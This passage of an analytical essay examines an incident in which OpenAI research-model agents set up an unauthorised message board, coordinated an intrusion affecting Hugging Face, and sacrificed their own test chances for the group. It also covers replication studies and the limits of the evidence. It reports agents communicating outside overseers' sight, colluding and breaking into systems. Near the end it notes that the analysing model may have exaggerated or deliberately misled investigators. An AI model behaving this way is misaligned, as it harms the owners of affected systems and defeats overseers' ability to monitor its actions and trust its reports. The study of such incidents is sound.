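Suppose an agent thinks it has a 2% chance of passing, and that its experiment would destroy that chance but raise the chances of 300 others by one percentage point each. It gives up 0.02 expected passes, and the others together gain three. It should volunteer if it values another agent's pass at even 1% of its own. An agent with an 80% chance of passing would have to value another's pass at more than a quarter of its own. So a slight preference for helping others is enough to make agents that will probably fail anyway give up their remaining chance of passing.

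The individual cases mostly fit this account. One agent with a very large budget left hesitated to end its run, then agreed after others pressed it, reasoning that its own prospects were probably close to nothing. The agent that had first proposed one type of experiment still had a good chance of passing. It prepared to run the experiment on itself but withdrew after deciding that the risk to its test outweighed the benefit. These are only anecdotes, but if the agents had been strongly loyal to the group, their willingness to make sacrifices for it should have depended less on what they had to lose.

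Obedience may explain some of the rest, as it may for the models in Rehm's experiment that voted to remove themselves. But nobody had recruited the first volunteers on the board, and some of them described their actions as altruistic.

### Where the willingness to help came from

OpenAI trains its models to work with other agents through an official collaboration tool, and believes the unauthorised communication began as a generalisation from that training. In one of the training runs behind the research model, OpenAI found that the more serious kinds of unauthorised communication rose sharply as training went on.

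Another LessWrong post, *Reward sacrifice in the Hugging Face incident may generalize*, hypothesizes more specifically that OpenAI rewarded groups of agents for their combined results. Suppose five agents each have a 20% chance of solving a task, and each is rewarded for the total number solved. On average they solve one. If one agent gives up its own task to find information that doubles the others' chances, the expected total rises to 1.6, so that agent earns more too. Training would then reinforce the sacrifice, and the habit might persist in a test where agents did not share a score. OpenAI used team rewards to train agents to play the video game Dota 2, but has not said whether it did so here.

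A reply to the post argues that agents may simply have learned to follow instructions they find in their surroundings. If so, how much they sacrifice should depend on assignments and pressure from recruiters. If they learned from shared rewards instead, they should sacrifice more when they expect the group to gain more. The shared-rewards explanation fits the first volunteers better, and the instruction-following explanation fits the recruited ones better, so both may be partly right.

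Two attempts to reproduce parts of the incident provide limited evidence, but both suggest that much of the behaviour depends on the individual model. Slocum, Palan and colleagues (2026), in *OpenAI-HuggingFace*, gave single agents an impossible task and simulated the presence of others. The models they tested seldom asked the others for help. They asked much more often when the researchers added a line to the prompt saying that the agent had been trained to collaborate, although a prompt is only a rough substitute for training. Willingness to cooperate also differed between versions of one model. In a related test, GLM 5.2 reasoned about other agents in 2% of runs, while GLM 5.3 did so in 92% and often shared what it had found.

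Wang, Alam and colleagues (2026), in *Replication of Agentic Security Events*, used a real group of 70 Claude Haiku 4.5 agents. Half could not finish because a key they needed had gone to another agent. When the configuration listed a message board, 11 of those 35 posted requests for their key. When it listed a read-only service instead, none of the 70 agents posted anything. So being stuck and knowing about a channel was enough to make some agents ask for help, without any special research model. But the experiment did not reproduce agents helping each other. None of the 233 agents that held somebody else's key, counted over all the runs, ever opened the board, so nobody received help.

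The agents' generosity may also have depended on their tasks. One agent's success did not prevent another's, so agents gave up much less by helping than Anthropic's copies would have, whose tasks conflicted.

If training made each agent willing to help any group it met, the shared model would explain the cooperation, which would not count as a collective drive in the sense used here. Such agents could still be dangerous together. Testing fresh copies of the research model would help settle the question, but outside researchers can't do this because OpenAI has deactivated the model and restricted access to it.

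### What happened when members left

Some turnover occurred during the incident, but nobody controlled it, as researchers did in the persistence tests on pairs of agents. The agent that founded the main board passed its notes to a newcomer with a larger budget, which became the most active coordinator. The work continued after the founder stopped leading it, but the newcomer had the same task and so had its own reason to continue.

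Early on July 12, a large share of the agents on the board stopped at the same moment, probably because an outside process ended their runs. The eleven agents that the AI analysis had identified as the intrusion's most important coordinators had all stopped by then or stopped soon afterwards. Activity fell sharply, which suggests that the group could not easily replace them. But many ordinary members stopped too, and the intrusion had produced little of use for the tests, so activity might have fallen anyway.

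Some habits did survive. After July 13, a later set of agents rediscovered the board and adopted the first group's method of proving who had written a message. In *Sticky Collusion*, newcomers could not read the memories of the agents they replaced, but here the board preserved what earlier agents had written. A practice could therefore outlast all its original members without any agent having a drive to sustain it.

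The rebuilt board that Anderson cites as a sign of selection has another possible explanation. The research model was trained while agents were using the earlier board, so the tendency to set one up may already have been in its weights.

### Limits of the evidence

Wijk and colleagues worked from about 1,300 transcripts, which OpenAI selected mostly by searching for agents that had come into contact with the board. Those agents produced well over 95% of the board's activity, so the record of the participants is nearly complete. But the transcripts leave out the many agents that never found the board, so the investigators could not compare stuck agents that met the group with stuck agents that didn't. That comparison would have been the best way to measure the group's own effect.

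GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models involved in the incident, did most of the analysis. The investigators checked parts of its work and found errors. They suspect that its summaries exaggerate how impressive and well coordinated the agents were, which would make the group look more like a single agent than it was. They cannot rule out that GPT-5.6 Sol misled them on purpose, and they did not have time to check the table of motives carefully.

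OpenAI limited the investigation to the period from June 26 to July 13, and nearly all the data date from July 7 or later. This excludes the agents' first improvised boards in May and their activity in the week after July 13. The investigation also did not examine how the behaviour arose in training, which would be the best evidence of whether it was a trained habit or developed within the group.

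The agents were also running with reduced safeguards. In a later test, OpenAI found that a model could be more than a hundred times less prone to breaking into systems when it ran with ChatGPT's usual software and instructions. The incident is therefore a poor guide to how often such groups would form in ordinary use. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*, notes that OpenAI did not publish the exact prompt it gave the agents. The prompt's wording could matter a lot, as it did in the pricing experiments.
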